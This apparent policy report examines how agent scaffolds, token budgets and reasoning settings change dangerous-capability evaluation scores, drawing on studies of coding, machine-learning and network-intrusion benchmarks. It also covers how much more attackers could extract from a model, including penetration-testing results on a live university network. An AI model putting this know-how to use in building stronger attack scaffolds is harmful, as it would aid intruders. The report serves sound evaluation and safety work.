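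With a description like this, evaluators can calculate how much work on a scaffold is enough. Suppose the group's ten members work for four months, or 40 person-months in total, and spend a quarter of that time on the scaffold and the rest on the operation itself. Evaluators would then have to put 10 person-months into their own scaffold. The EU chapter suggests at least 20 business days, or about one month, for most evaluations. Ten engineers working full time could do that much work in a month, but three could not. The one-quarter share is a guess, but a regulator could set it in advance, and a company can document how many people worked on a harness and for how long.

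Developers and attackers may get different results from the same effort, because the developer's engineers know the model better than any outsider does, while professional intruders know more about networks. The EU chapter requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question, which should reduce the intruders' advantage. A reviewer could also ask whether the score was still rising when the time ran out. If it was, attackers might get further with only slightly more work.

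The attacker's budget matters even if the scaffold stays the same, because a low success rate per attempt can add up to a high chance of success over many attempts. Take an invented example in which a model breaks into a certain network on 1 per cent of attempts and each attempt costs €1,000. A novice with €1,000 gets one attempt and a 1 per cent chance. If the professional group sets aside €200,000, it gets 200 attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, if the attempts are independent. They may not be, because a failed attempt could alert the defenders or the scaffold could fail for the same reason every time.

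Naming an attacker gives the developer a new way to make the test easier, by choosing a weak attacker. But that choice is much easier to challenge than a scaffold's hidden flaws. An outsider with no access to the model can argue that a company is wrong to consider only novices, and point to real groups with more money and skill.

### From the novice to the state team

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder with missing rungs. The model can supply some of those rungs, and different attackers lack different ones. CSIS recommends tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can achieve with and without the model.

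Public frameworks are a nearly sufficient standard when the attacker is a novice. Someone who cannot write a scaffold will download one, probably keep the default settings, and perhaps pay for a commercial agent. A developer that configures the best public frameworks properly and runs them on a budget the novice could afford will probably get more out of the model than the novice would. If the model fails under those conditions, that is good evidence for an inability claim, at least until someone publishes a better framework.

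Novices may not stay so limited, because a model that writes good code can help them improve the scaffold it runs in, which makes their own programming skill matter less. Evaluators could test for this by giving the model a public framework and time to adapt it before the dangerous tasks begin. They should also allow for a novice who buys a better scaffold from a criminal who can build one.

A state team is at the other extreme. It can write a scaffold for a single target, connect it to tools that no public framework supports, and rehearse on a copy of the target network. If it has the model's weights, it can also train the model to work in that scaffold. A developer whose harness matches OpenHands has shown very little about what such a team could do. To find out, the developer would need its own specialists working for months, or help from a government that employs such people.

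The same test result may therefore support one claim and not another. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns help to novices, whom OpenAI defines as people with a basic relevant technical background. One way a model can reach the Critical threshold is by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. If a model performs poorly in a good public framework with the right biology tools installed, that might reasonably support the claim that it is below High. To show that it is also below Critical, the developer would have to consider what an expert could build around it.

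For the strongest attackers, a bare inability claim may be the wrong argument. A state that can already break into a power company's network will still be able to do so with the model's help, whatever a scaffold comparison shows. It is more useful to measure how much the model adds, as CSIS recommends. This requires a trial in which skilled people attempt the operation with and without the model, and those who have the model should be free to use their own scaffold.

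## How much the choice of scaffold changes scores

All four positions depend on how much a model's score changes with the scaffold. If a model scores about the same with any competent scaffold, a free public one is a good enough reference, and tracking leaderboards or imitating attackers adds little. OpenAI's two scores for o3-mini were 22 points apart, which suggests that the choice matters a great deal, but they come from a single model in January 2025. Researchers made many more comparisons in 2026, mostly on software, office and general assistant tasks.

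### Commercial coding agents against METR's own scaffolds

METR takes most of its time-horizon measurements in two scaffolds, a plain ReAct loop and Triframe. In Triframe, the model writes itself advice before every step, proposes several actions in parallel and rates them, and the scaffold carries out only the highest-rated one. Sceptics doubted METR's results because Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much work into their own scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR therefore measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared them with its earlier measurements of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

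Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7 per cent of bootstrap samples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5 per cent. Each bootstrap sample is a random draw from the experiment's results, with repeats allowed, from which both time horizons are calculated again. Doing this many times shows how much the comparison depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite. Claude Code came out ahead in about half of the samples, so the data give no reason to prefer either scaffold for Opus 4.5. Triframe came out ahead of Codex in about 85 per cent, which leans towards METR's scaffold but falls short of the 97.5 per cent that a conventional significance test would require.

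The percentages show which scaffold probably did better, but not by how much. The scaffolds could be equally good, or one could be moderately better by a margin that METR's suite is too small to detect.

METR lists several reasons why the commercial agents might do better than it found. Its software for running them was still rough, and it thinks a prompt telling the agents not to give up early could help moderately. GPT-5 often ended a run in Codex by offering more help, although there was no user to respond. OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model, might also suit Codex better. METR doubted that using it would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would be large, equal to nearly five months of progress on AISI's February estimate for hacking tasks. The token budget seems to have mattered little, since quadrupling Claude Code's barely changed its result.

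*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* disputes that scaffolds matter so little. It argues that much of the improvement in real-world capabilities between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, not from better models. METR replied in the post's discussion that it had tested both tools. The two views may be compatible, because engineers usually check on these agents as they work, whereas METR leaves them alone. An attacker may work more like the engineers, supervising the agent as it runs.

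### Similar scores on software tasks

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three open-source agents, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, on 50 command-line tasks. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48 per cent of the tasks in Goose and 50 per cent in each of the other two. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38 per cent in Goose and 46 per cent in each of the others. This 8-point gap was the largest, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0 to 18 points. With only 50 tasks, the experiment had little chance of detecting a 5-point gap.

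The agents differed much more in token use. OpenCode used 1.1 to 1.5 million tokens per solved task, roughly 40 times as many as Goose, which used about 30,000 to 40,000. That ratio may be too high. For Qwen, Goose's figure works out to about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 for each of 18 turns. An agent normally sends the whole conversation to the model at every turn, and 750 tokens is hardly enough for that. Vats and Golev list differences in how the agents count tokens as one likely cause of the gap.

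Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured how much scores change when the same scaffold is run again, which neither METR's comparison nor the one just described shows. They ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. They also cut off internet access, because in 71 per cent of their early runs with Chinese models the agent had downloaded the published fix.

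No scaffold consistently scored highest on the 45 hardest tasks. In the median comparison, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Switching models changed the outcome of 26 per cent.

Four of the models also attempted the other 447 tasks, giving enough data to limit how large the differences between scaffolds could be. In eight of twelve comparisons, Liu and Han ruled out a gap of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90 per cent interval from -0.9 to 1.2, even though the two agents are very different. Claude Code sends the model 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions at every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

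Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the study, solved 36 or 37 of the hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 of the other tasks, it scored 95.1 per cent in Claude Code, 93.1 per cent in mini-SWE-agent and 93.4 per cent in OpenCode.

Those scores are high enough to cast doubt on the benchmark. In Claude Code, Opus 5.5 solved about 93 per cent of all the SWE-bench Verified tasks that Liu and Han used. OpenAI's audit had implied that a model without prior exposure to the tasks could reach only about 84 per cent, if none of the faulty tasks was solvable. Some of the faulty tasks may be solvable, but Opus 5.5 may also have memorised some fixes in training, and a model that has memorised a fix needs little help from its scaffold. The benchmark may therefore understate how much scaffolds differ on unfamiliar work. Liu and Han's two other benchmarks, on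 spreadsheets and data analysis, also showed no scaffold to be clearly best, though they ran only one model on them.

Cost differences between scaffolds were smaller than in Vats and Golev's study and depended on the model. The most expensive scaffold cost 8 per cent more than the cheapest with Opus 5.5 on the hardest tasks, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite its short prompt, because the model took 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code. Scaffolds that score the same with a large budget may therefore score differently with a small one, because the scaffold that needs more tokens runs out first.

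### Wider gaps on assistant and office tasks

GAIA's questions require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace gave each model three attempts at 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2. The first scaffold was the standard ReAct agent from Inspect's public library of evaluations. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. In the third, the model wrote a plan and then carried it out in a fresh conversation.

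| Model and level | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Level 1 | 45.9% | 48.3% | 23.4% | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Level 1 | 66.0% | 78.9% | 79.5% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Level 1 | 83.0% | 80.7% | 83.6% | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Level 1 | 78.6% | 83.0% | 84.3% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5, Level 1 | 81.1% | 84.3% | 84.9% | 4 |
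| Claude Haiku 4.5, Level 2 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Level 2 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Level 2 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Level 2 | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 |
| GPT-5.5, Level 2 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 |

Inspect's default ReAct agent scored lowest for four of the five models on the harder questions. With Opus 4.7, Anthropic's best model in the study, it scored 28 points below the best scaffold, so an evaluator who used it as the reference would have badly underestimated that model.

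The gap looks larger than the choice of scaffold alone would make it, partly because the table leaves out 314 runs that a fault in Anthropic's web tool spoiled. Nearly all of them were in the two planning scaffolds. If those runs count as failures, the gap for Opus 4.7 on Level 2 falls from 28 points to 14. The fault arose in runs where Inspect had already deleted older material from the conversation. These were presumably long runs on difficult questions, so leaving them out probably raises the planning scaffolds' scores. The true gap is likely between 14 and 28 points.

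The scaffolds also had different tools. The ReAct agent had a web browser instead of the search tool the others had, and it had no text editor. Only the two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and they scored within 5 points of each other with Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 at both levels. On Level 2, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 11 points higher when it planned first and then executed, while Haiku 4.5 scored 26 points lower.

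Starace also turned off every model's reasoning mode to save money. A separate planning step may partly make up for the missing reasoning. If so, it would help less in normal use, with reasoning on. The tools and the reasoning setting could therefore matter more than the loop for a regulator specifying a reference.

Studies of office work found gaps of intermediate size. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) ran ten models in seven agents on 274 tasks such as updating business records and preparing reports. For nine models, the best and worst agents were between 5.0 and 9.5 points apart. The tenth, Alibaba's small Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 points in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. *OfficePrism* (2026) compared ten models in five scaffolds and found a median gap of 8.6 points and a maximum of 15.4.

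Part of these gaps is luck, because Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, and the difference between the best and worst of several scores grows with the number of scores. If seven agents were equally good and their scores typically varied by 1.5 points between runs, about what Bjarnason and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified, the highest score would still exceed the lowest by about 4 points on average (2.7 × 1.5). A gap of 5 points is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but a gap of 9.5 points probably reflects one.

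Very small experiments can produce large score gaps by chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's score on simulated customer service differed by 26.7 percentage points between scaffolds, but this was a difference of 4 tasks out of 15 and was not statistically significant.

### Scaffolds that withhold what a model needs

The largest gaps seem to arise when a scaffold lacks something the model relies on. A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation maintains. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9 per cent in a set-up that preserves its reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The second set-up also cost less, at $19,000 compared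 with $26,000.

The same two features had already raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, according to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. ARC Prize responded that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. But anyone who used the standard score as evidence of what GPT-6 Astra could not do would have underestimated it by 37 points.

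Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 achieved that score with the company's open-source agent kit, compared with 30.16 per cent without it. The two scores may come from different sets of games, but an evaluator could download the kit and check.

Missing tools can lower a score as much as missing memory. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, scored 62.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, but it scored only 26 per cent on the public SWE-bench leaderboard. Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, found one cause in the leaderboard's logs. The model had called a patching tool 860 times, but the scaffold did not provide one. OpenAI had evidently trained the model to edit files with that tool.

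Mavrin worked out which other tools the model expected, added them to a scaffold based on mini-SWE-agent, and used the message format from the model's training. With this scaffold, the smaller gpt-oss-20b solved 60.4 per cent of the tasks, almost exactly the 60.7 per cent that OpenAI published. METR would presumably classify most of the lost successes as spurious failures.

Faulty connections between agents and benchmarks may also explain some of the widest published gaps. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a benchmark on which changing the scaffold shifted scores by 27.4 points, nearly as much as changing the model (29.4). Liu and Han note that one agent in that study scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal adapter (the code linking it to the benchmark) and 73.4 per cent with a full one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a swing of nearly 48 points for a single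 model on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. A gap that large suggests a failure in one scaffold more than unusually good design in the other.

A short comparison with a suitable public scaffold would reveal failures this large. But someone who used the leaderboard's scaffold as the minimum standard for gpt-oss-120b would have approved almost any harness.

### Which scaffold suits which model

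The best public scaffold depends on the model. METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. METR's February comparison therefore measured each commercial agent against the METR scaffold that probably suited its model better. Codex might have looked stronger if METR had compared it only with ReAct.

Liu and Han found the same kind of reversal with OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B, it scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the larger set of tasks, probably because it does not ask the model to continue when a reply exceeds the length limit. Replies exceeded the limit in 34 of its runs, and 33 of those runs failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent.

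Training a model on runs from one scaffold can make its score depend more on that scaffold. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) note in *DCAS* that most public training data for open coding agents comes from runs in OpenHands. They tested several models of about 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on SWE-bench Verified in four scaffolds. Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, which was trained on OpenHands runs, scored 49.7 per cent in OpenHands, 46.0 in Claude Code, 35.8 in OpenCode and 20.4 in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B's score fell from 52.6 per cent to 8.4 in OpenCode, mainly because OpenCode could not read the format of the model's tool calls.

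Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the drop to this extra training, because the base models' scores varied by fewer points. The evidence is mixed. The base model Qwen3-32B fell from 29.0 per cent in OpenHands to 8.0 in mini-SWE-agent, losing 72 per cent of its successes. SWE-Lego, which was trained on OpenHands runs, lost only 29 per cent (52.6 to 37.6). Some of the drop may also come from differences in how teams ran the tests, because Thangarajah and colleagues ran the other scaffolds themselves but took most of the trained models' OpenHands scores from other teams' reports.

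Whatever the cause, the size of the drop matters for inability claims. An evaluator who tested the Nebius model only in mini-SWE-agent would have missed more than half of what it could do in OpenHands, which an attacker could use instead. Testing only in public scaffolds would be a similar mistake for a model that a company has trained on its own private tools.

Evaluators can reduce the mismatch by offering tools that several model families know. Epoch AI's scaffold for SWE-bench Verified is a simple loop with a command line, an Anthropic-style text editor and an OpenAI-style patching tool. Epoch introduced a major upgrade on 12 February 2026 and says performance improved significantly, but gives no figure. It changed the test environments and token limits at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the scaffold. Epoch sensibly reran key models and removed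 older results from its default graph.

Choosing a different scaffold for each model may bring only a modest benefit once the scaffolds work properly. Yao and colleagues chose the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks and tested those choices on another. Compared with using one scaffold for every model, this raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.6 percentage points and left the average score almost unchanged.

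### When one success matters

Two scaffolds with the same average score can solve different tasks. In Vats and Golev's study, OpenCode and OpenHands had equal average scores with each of the two models. But on the eight tasks that required a new program, OpenHands succeeded in 69 per cent of attempts (11 successes) and OpenCode in 38 per cent (6 successes). With so few successes, the gap may be due to chance, but a real gap would not show up in the averages either.

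*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading open-source scaffolds on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, all with GPT-4o. The best scaffold solved 147 tasks and the five together solved 184, but only 52 tasks were solved by all five.

Suppose those 184 tasks were attacks. An evaluator using the best scaffold would have missed 37 of them (20 per cent), and one using any of the other four would have missed between 65 and 82 (35 to 45 per cent). If a model were capable of just one attack, an evaluator using the best scaffold would still have a one-in-five chance of missing it and reporting that the model could carry out none.

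The risk of missing every attack falls quickly as the model becomes capable of more of them. If the model is capable of three attacks and misses are independent, the best scaffold would miss all three about 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³) and the worst about 9 per cent (0.45³). Relying on one scaffold is therefore riskiest when a dangerous ability is just emerging.

However, using five scaffolds also means making five attempts, and repeated attempts would solve more tasks even with a single scaffold. For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose that two runs of the same scaffold disagree on 13 per cent of tasks, as in Liu and Han's hardest set, and that success rates on the tasks with inconsistent results are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. Five runs of one scaffold would then solve about 13 percentage points more tasks than one run. Hao and colleagues' five scaffolds together solved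 12 points more than the best one alone. GPT-4o may have been more or less consistent than the models Liu and Han tested, but luck could plausibly account for the whole gain.

Liu and Han tested more directly whether each scaffold reliably solves tasks that others cannot. For two models, they found the tasks that exactly one of a pair of scaffolds solved in each of two runs. The same scaffold solved the task both times in 5 cases, and a different one did each time in 7, which is about what chance would produce. When they compared models instead of scaffolds, the same model solved the task both times in 10 of 15 cases. The samples are small, but the results suggest that an evaluator looking for a single success would gain more from extra attempts than from extra scaffolds.

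*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) supports the same conclusion. On 36 AI research tasks, changing the scaffold moved one model's average over three attempts by 0.055, but no model's best-of-three score moved by more than 0.035. Dividing the attempts between two different scaffolds may be the easiest precaution. If luck explains most of the difference between scaffolds, the evaluator loses little, and if one scaffold suits the model badly, comparing it with the other may reveal the problem.

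### Newer models

Older models' scores depended heavily on the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists SWE-bench Verified scores ranging from 33.6 to 53.6 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Claude Opus 4.5, it lists 76.8 per cent in mini-SWE-agent and 77.6 per cent in OpenHands. AISI's trend lines for simple and leading scaffolds converged in 2025, and Yao and colleagues found that stronger models varied less between agents.

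The convergence does not always hold. Starace predicted that the strongest models would depend least on their scaffolds, but Anthropic's strongest model in the study had the largest gap on the harder questions. More recently, GPT-6 Astra had a 37-point gap on ARC-AGI-3. Capable models seem to need less guidance on familiar work such as software repair, but they still need a scaffold that preserves their reasoning and provides tools they can use.

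For recent frontier models on software tasks, a well-configured public scaffold therefore looks like an adequate reference. Claude Code, a leading developer's product, gained at most a few points over a free scaffold whose core is 100 lines of code. For office and assistant work, a regulator should expect gaps of 5 to 10 points between scaffolds, and would do better to name two different public scaffolds than to search for the best one. In both cases, someone has to check that the scaffold works with the model before trusting a low score.

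A small difference between scaffolds can matter when scores are close to zero. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 2 per cent of attempts in one scaffold and 4 per cent in another. Few of these experiments could have detected that difference, but over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 64 per cent in the first scaffold and 87 per cent in the second. An evaluator who made only ten attempts would see no successes 82 per cent of the time in the first scaffold and 66 per cent in the second, and might then report that the model could not carry out the attack.

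## Whether general-purpose frameworks lag in cyber and AI research tasks

Most of the evidence that scaffolds have converged comes from software repair. But the inability claims developers make are about more dangerous work, such as breaking into networks or automating AI research, where a framework tuned on bug reports could still fall behind. Running the same model in a general scaffold and in one built for the dangerous task would test this directly.

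### Machine-learning competitions

OpenAI built *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) to measure AI research skills, partly for risk assessment. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the most accurate model on a dataset. An agent has 24 hours to produce predictions and wins a medal if it would have placed high enough among the original human entrants. The paper proposes the benchmark as a measure for the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

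Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o in three public scaffolds. AIDE, which its developers built for Kaggle competitions, searches through a branching tree of candidate solutions. It won medals in 8.7 per cent of competitions, compared with 4.4 per cent for OpenHands and 0.8 per cent for MLAB, both general-purpose agents. The gap between AIDE and OpenHands is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. A developer that used OpenHands as its reference in 2024 would have missed about half of the medals GPT-4o could win with free software.

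Some of that gap probably came from how long the agents kept working. OpenHands and MLAB tended to end their runs early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to use the full 24 hours. AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its score until the time ran out or it had produced 500 candidates. OpenHands made valid submissions almost as often as AIDE (52 per cent against 55) but did not go on to improve them. A few lines of code can make a general framework keep prompting the model as AIDE does.

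By late 2026, a general agent could match a specialised one on the easier competitions. *MLExpert* (2026) tested several models on MLE-bench Lite, the benchmark's 22 least complex competitions, in its own machine-learning harness and in Claude Code. GLM-5.3 won medals in 72.7 per cent of competitions in the specialised harness and 77.3 per cent in Claude Code, a difference of one competition. Kimi-K3 scored 72.7 per cent in both. The weaker Nex-N2.5-mini did better in the specialised harness, scoring 47.0 per cent compared with 36.4 per cent in Claude Code.

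That resembles the pattern in software repair, where stronger models needed less help. But 22 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate gap, and the harder competitions may reward specialised design more. Other comparisons still find large effects. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that the same base model performed very differently across machine-learning scaffolds. In *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), which uses real research code, GPT-5 did better in one scaffold than in the other at every budget tested, but the benefit depended on the model.

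General and specialised scaffolds are also becoming harder to tell apart. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) built its machine-learning harness on OpenCode, a general coding agent. If specialists build this way, a regulator could name the general framework as the base and list the additions needed for a test of AI research.

### The current leaders on MLE-bench

*Pro² Agent* (2026) reports the highest recent score. Its agent won medals in 57 of the 75 competitions (76.0 per cent) in a single run with 48 hours per task. This was 5.3 percentage points ahead of the next best system, AIBuildAI-2, in a comparison limited to systems that had not used feedback from the test answers.

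The official leaderboard for OpenAI's *mle bench* records whether each system's source code is available. In April 2026, the top entry was Disarray, a closed-source system that scored 77.8 per cent, but its developers had acknowledged using leaked test answers. Among entries without known leakage, two systems tied at 61.3 per cent: the closed PiEvolve, from January, and the open MLEvolve, from February. Both relied mainly on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but MLEvolve took 12 hours per task, half as long as PiEvolve. When PiEvolve was also given 12 hours, it scored 52.0 per cent.

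So a regulator that required public code would have lost nothing, at least among the entries without known leakage. But all of these systems specialise in machine learning. The only OpenHands entry dates from October 2024 and used GPT-4o. Both the models and the framework have changed since, so we can infer almost nothing from its 4.9 per cent result about how a current model would do in OpenHands.

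Comparing a developer's own run with the leaderboard is also risky. *Praxist* (2026) tested its agent and Claude Code on all 75 competitions on the same hardware, but did not compare the results with the public leaderboard because its entrants follow different conventions. A developer wanting to show that its harness is good enough would likewise have to rerun the reference framework rather than rely on its leaderboard score.

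Public code may not include everything that produced a score. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) describes HASTE, a system that saves reusable skills as it works. On MLE-bench Lite, it won medals in 40.9 per cent of tasks when it started with no saved skills, and in 77.3 per cent after building up skills over a long campaign. Someone who downloaded the program without the saved skills would presumably start near the lower figure. An attacker could build up a similar library, so an evaluator using such a system would need to let it practise on separate tasks first.

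### Reproducing flaws in real software

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest comparisons on cyber tasks, found no clear advantage for specialised scaffolds. It uses 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. For each one, the agent receives the source code and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The input has to crash the old version of the program but not the repaired one, so a computer can check the answer.

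The group ran GPT-4.1 in four public agents at an average cost of about two dollars per task. Two are general coding agents (OpenHands and OpenAI's Codex CLI), and two were designed for capture-the-flag exercises (EnIGMA and the agent from the Cybench benchmark). All four had similar success rates, and the best solved somewhat more than 9 per cent of the tasks. Together they solved 18.4 per cent, though part of that gain comes from having four attempts at each task.

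The amount of reasoning mattered much more. In OpenHands, GPT-5 solved 7.7 per cent of a 300-task subset with minimal reasoning and 22.0 per cent with high reasoning. A regulator that specified OpenHands but let the developer choose the reasoning setting would have allowed the score to fall by almost two thirds. Early stopping was also a problem again, as OpenAI's o4-mini did badly partly because it kept asking a non-existent user for confirmation.

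A general framework was also enough to show that models can find previously unreported vulnerabilities, without a specialised hacking scaffold. Wang and colleagues used OpenHands to search 431 open-source projects and confirmed 7 new vulnerabilities with GPT-4.1 and 22 with GPT-5, including 4 that both models found.

However, CyberGym is a favourable test for coding agents. The agent has the source code, a description of the flaw and a program it can run any number of times, so the task is close to ordinary debugging. All the flaws are memory errors, mainly in C and C++ programs. An intruder on an unfamiliar network, by contrast, has to decide where to look, keep track of many machines and recognise which findings matter.

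### Testing on a live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents and ten human professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers had built ARTEMIS, a scaffold in which a supervisor directs several helper agents and a separate module checks their findings. The score added up the technical difficulty and severity of each vulnerability found. The professionals scored between 25.4 and 111.4.

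Five of the scaffolds used GPT-5 throughout, which makes them the most useful comparison.

| Scaffold with GPT-5 | Built for | Valid findings | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Security testing | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex | Programming | 4 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent | Capture-the-flag exercises | 4 | 19.4 |
| Incalmo | Attacks across several machines | 0 | 0 |
| MAPTA | Web security testing | 0 | 0 |

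The best specialised scaffold beat Codex, the general-purpose one, by 14.6 points, but Codex beat the other three specialised scaffolds, CyAgent, Incalmo and MAPTA. CyAgent, the Cybench agent, had done about as well as Codex on CyberGym. Incalmo got stuck early because its plan was too rigid, and the model refused the task in MAPTA. Whether a scaffold was built for security was therefore a poor guide to how well it performed on this network.

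ARTEMIS outscored Codex mostly because its findings were more difficult, earning 24.2 points for difficulty compared with 12.6. The seriousness scores were nearly equal, at 29 and 26. Each scaffold was run only once, and ARTEMIS produced six valid findings to Codex's four, so the exact size of the gap means little. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were too small for proper statistical tests.

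The advantage disappeared on simpler tasks. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6 per cent of the exercises in ARTEMIS and 45.9 per cent in CyAgent, a difference of about one exercise. The group attributes this to chance and had not expected a large gain, because ARTEMIS helps a model plan and organise a long operation but adds no security knowledge. A regulator that compared the two scaffolds only on short exercises would have judged them equal, even though ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as high on the network.

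Refusals complicate the comparison. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, refused the task, while a second version of ARTEMIS that used Sonnet 4 for its helper agents had no refusals. This difference matters to an outside evaluator who has only the public model, but ARTEMIS would lose this part of its advantage if the model were a version that rarely refuses.

Lin and colleagues released ARTEMIS with the paper, arguing that this added little risk because similar tools were already available and easy to make. Anyone can now use it, including evaluators and attackers, so a developer can no longer dismiss it as a private tool that an attacker is unlikely to have.

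### How much of the lead was budget

ARTEMIS also worked for much longer than Codex and CyAgent. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, of which the first 10 counted. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost $291 in total. An evaluator could have restarted Codex 30 times in 10 hours and pooled the results. The experiment did not try this, so it cannot separate the benefit of a better design from the benefit of doing more work.

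Evidence from AISI suggests that letting models work longer can by itself greatly improve their results on hacking tasks. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the security company Irregular gave models up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns per attempt. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less.

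The success rate rose by roughly the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that might go from 5 per cent at 2 million tokens to 30 per cent at 50 million. That is just over four and a half doublings, so each would add about 5 points. In this example, doubling the budget would make as much difference as switching from the worst to the best of several scaffolds did for some models on office work.

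Even attackers with little money can afford these budgets. An attempt at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The novice in the cyber safety case template has $1,000 to spend, enough for about a hundred attempts at the average cost.

AISI later tested whether other kinds of task respond in the same way. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks with a single ReAct scaffold built in Inspect. They raised the token limits, summarised long histories and let the models submit more than one answer. The table gives the average gain from raising the budget above the largest that evaluators commonly use.

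| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

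Budget still matters on software tasks, despite the small gains there. Evaluators already give those tasks millions of tokens, and AISI reports a gain of about 25 per cent on the two software benchmarks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million. On HealthBench, more tokens barely helped, even though the usual budget is tiny. The model cannot test whether its medical advice is right, whereas it can often see whether an exploit worked.

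McFadyen and colleagues also reanalysed AISI's earlier hacking results and found that, on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. But the paper's threshold for "still improving" is low. With five attempts per task, a model would meet it if two of its 355 attempts succeeded in the second half of the budget. The finding is good evidence that the models had not completely levelled off, but weak evidence that another 50 million tokens would add much.

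The longer network simulations depend even more on budget. No model could finish the 32-step attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours for it. In AISI's later tests, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos version also completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

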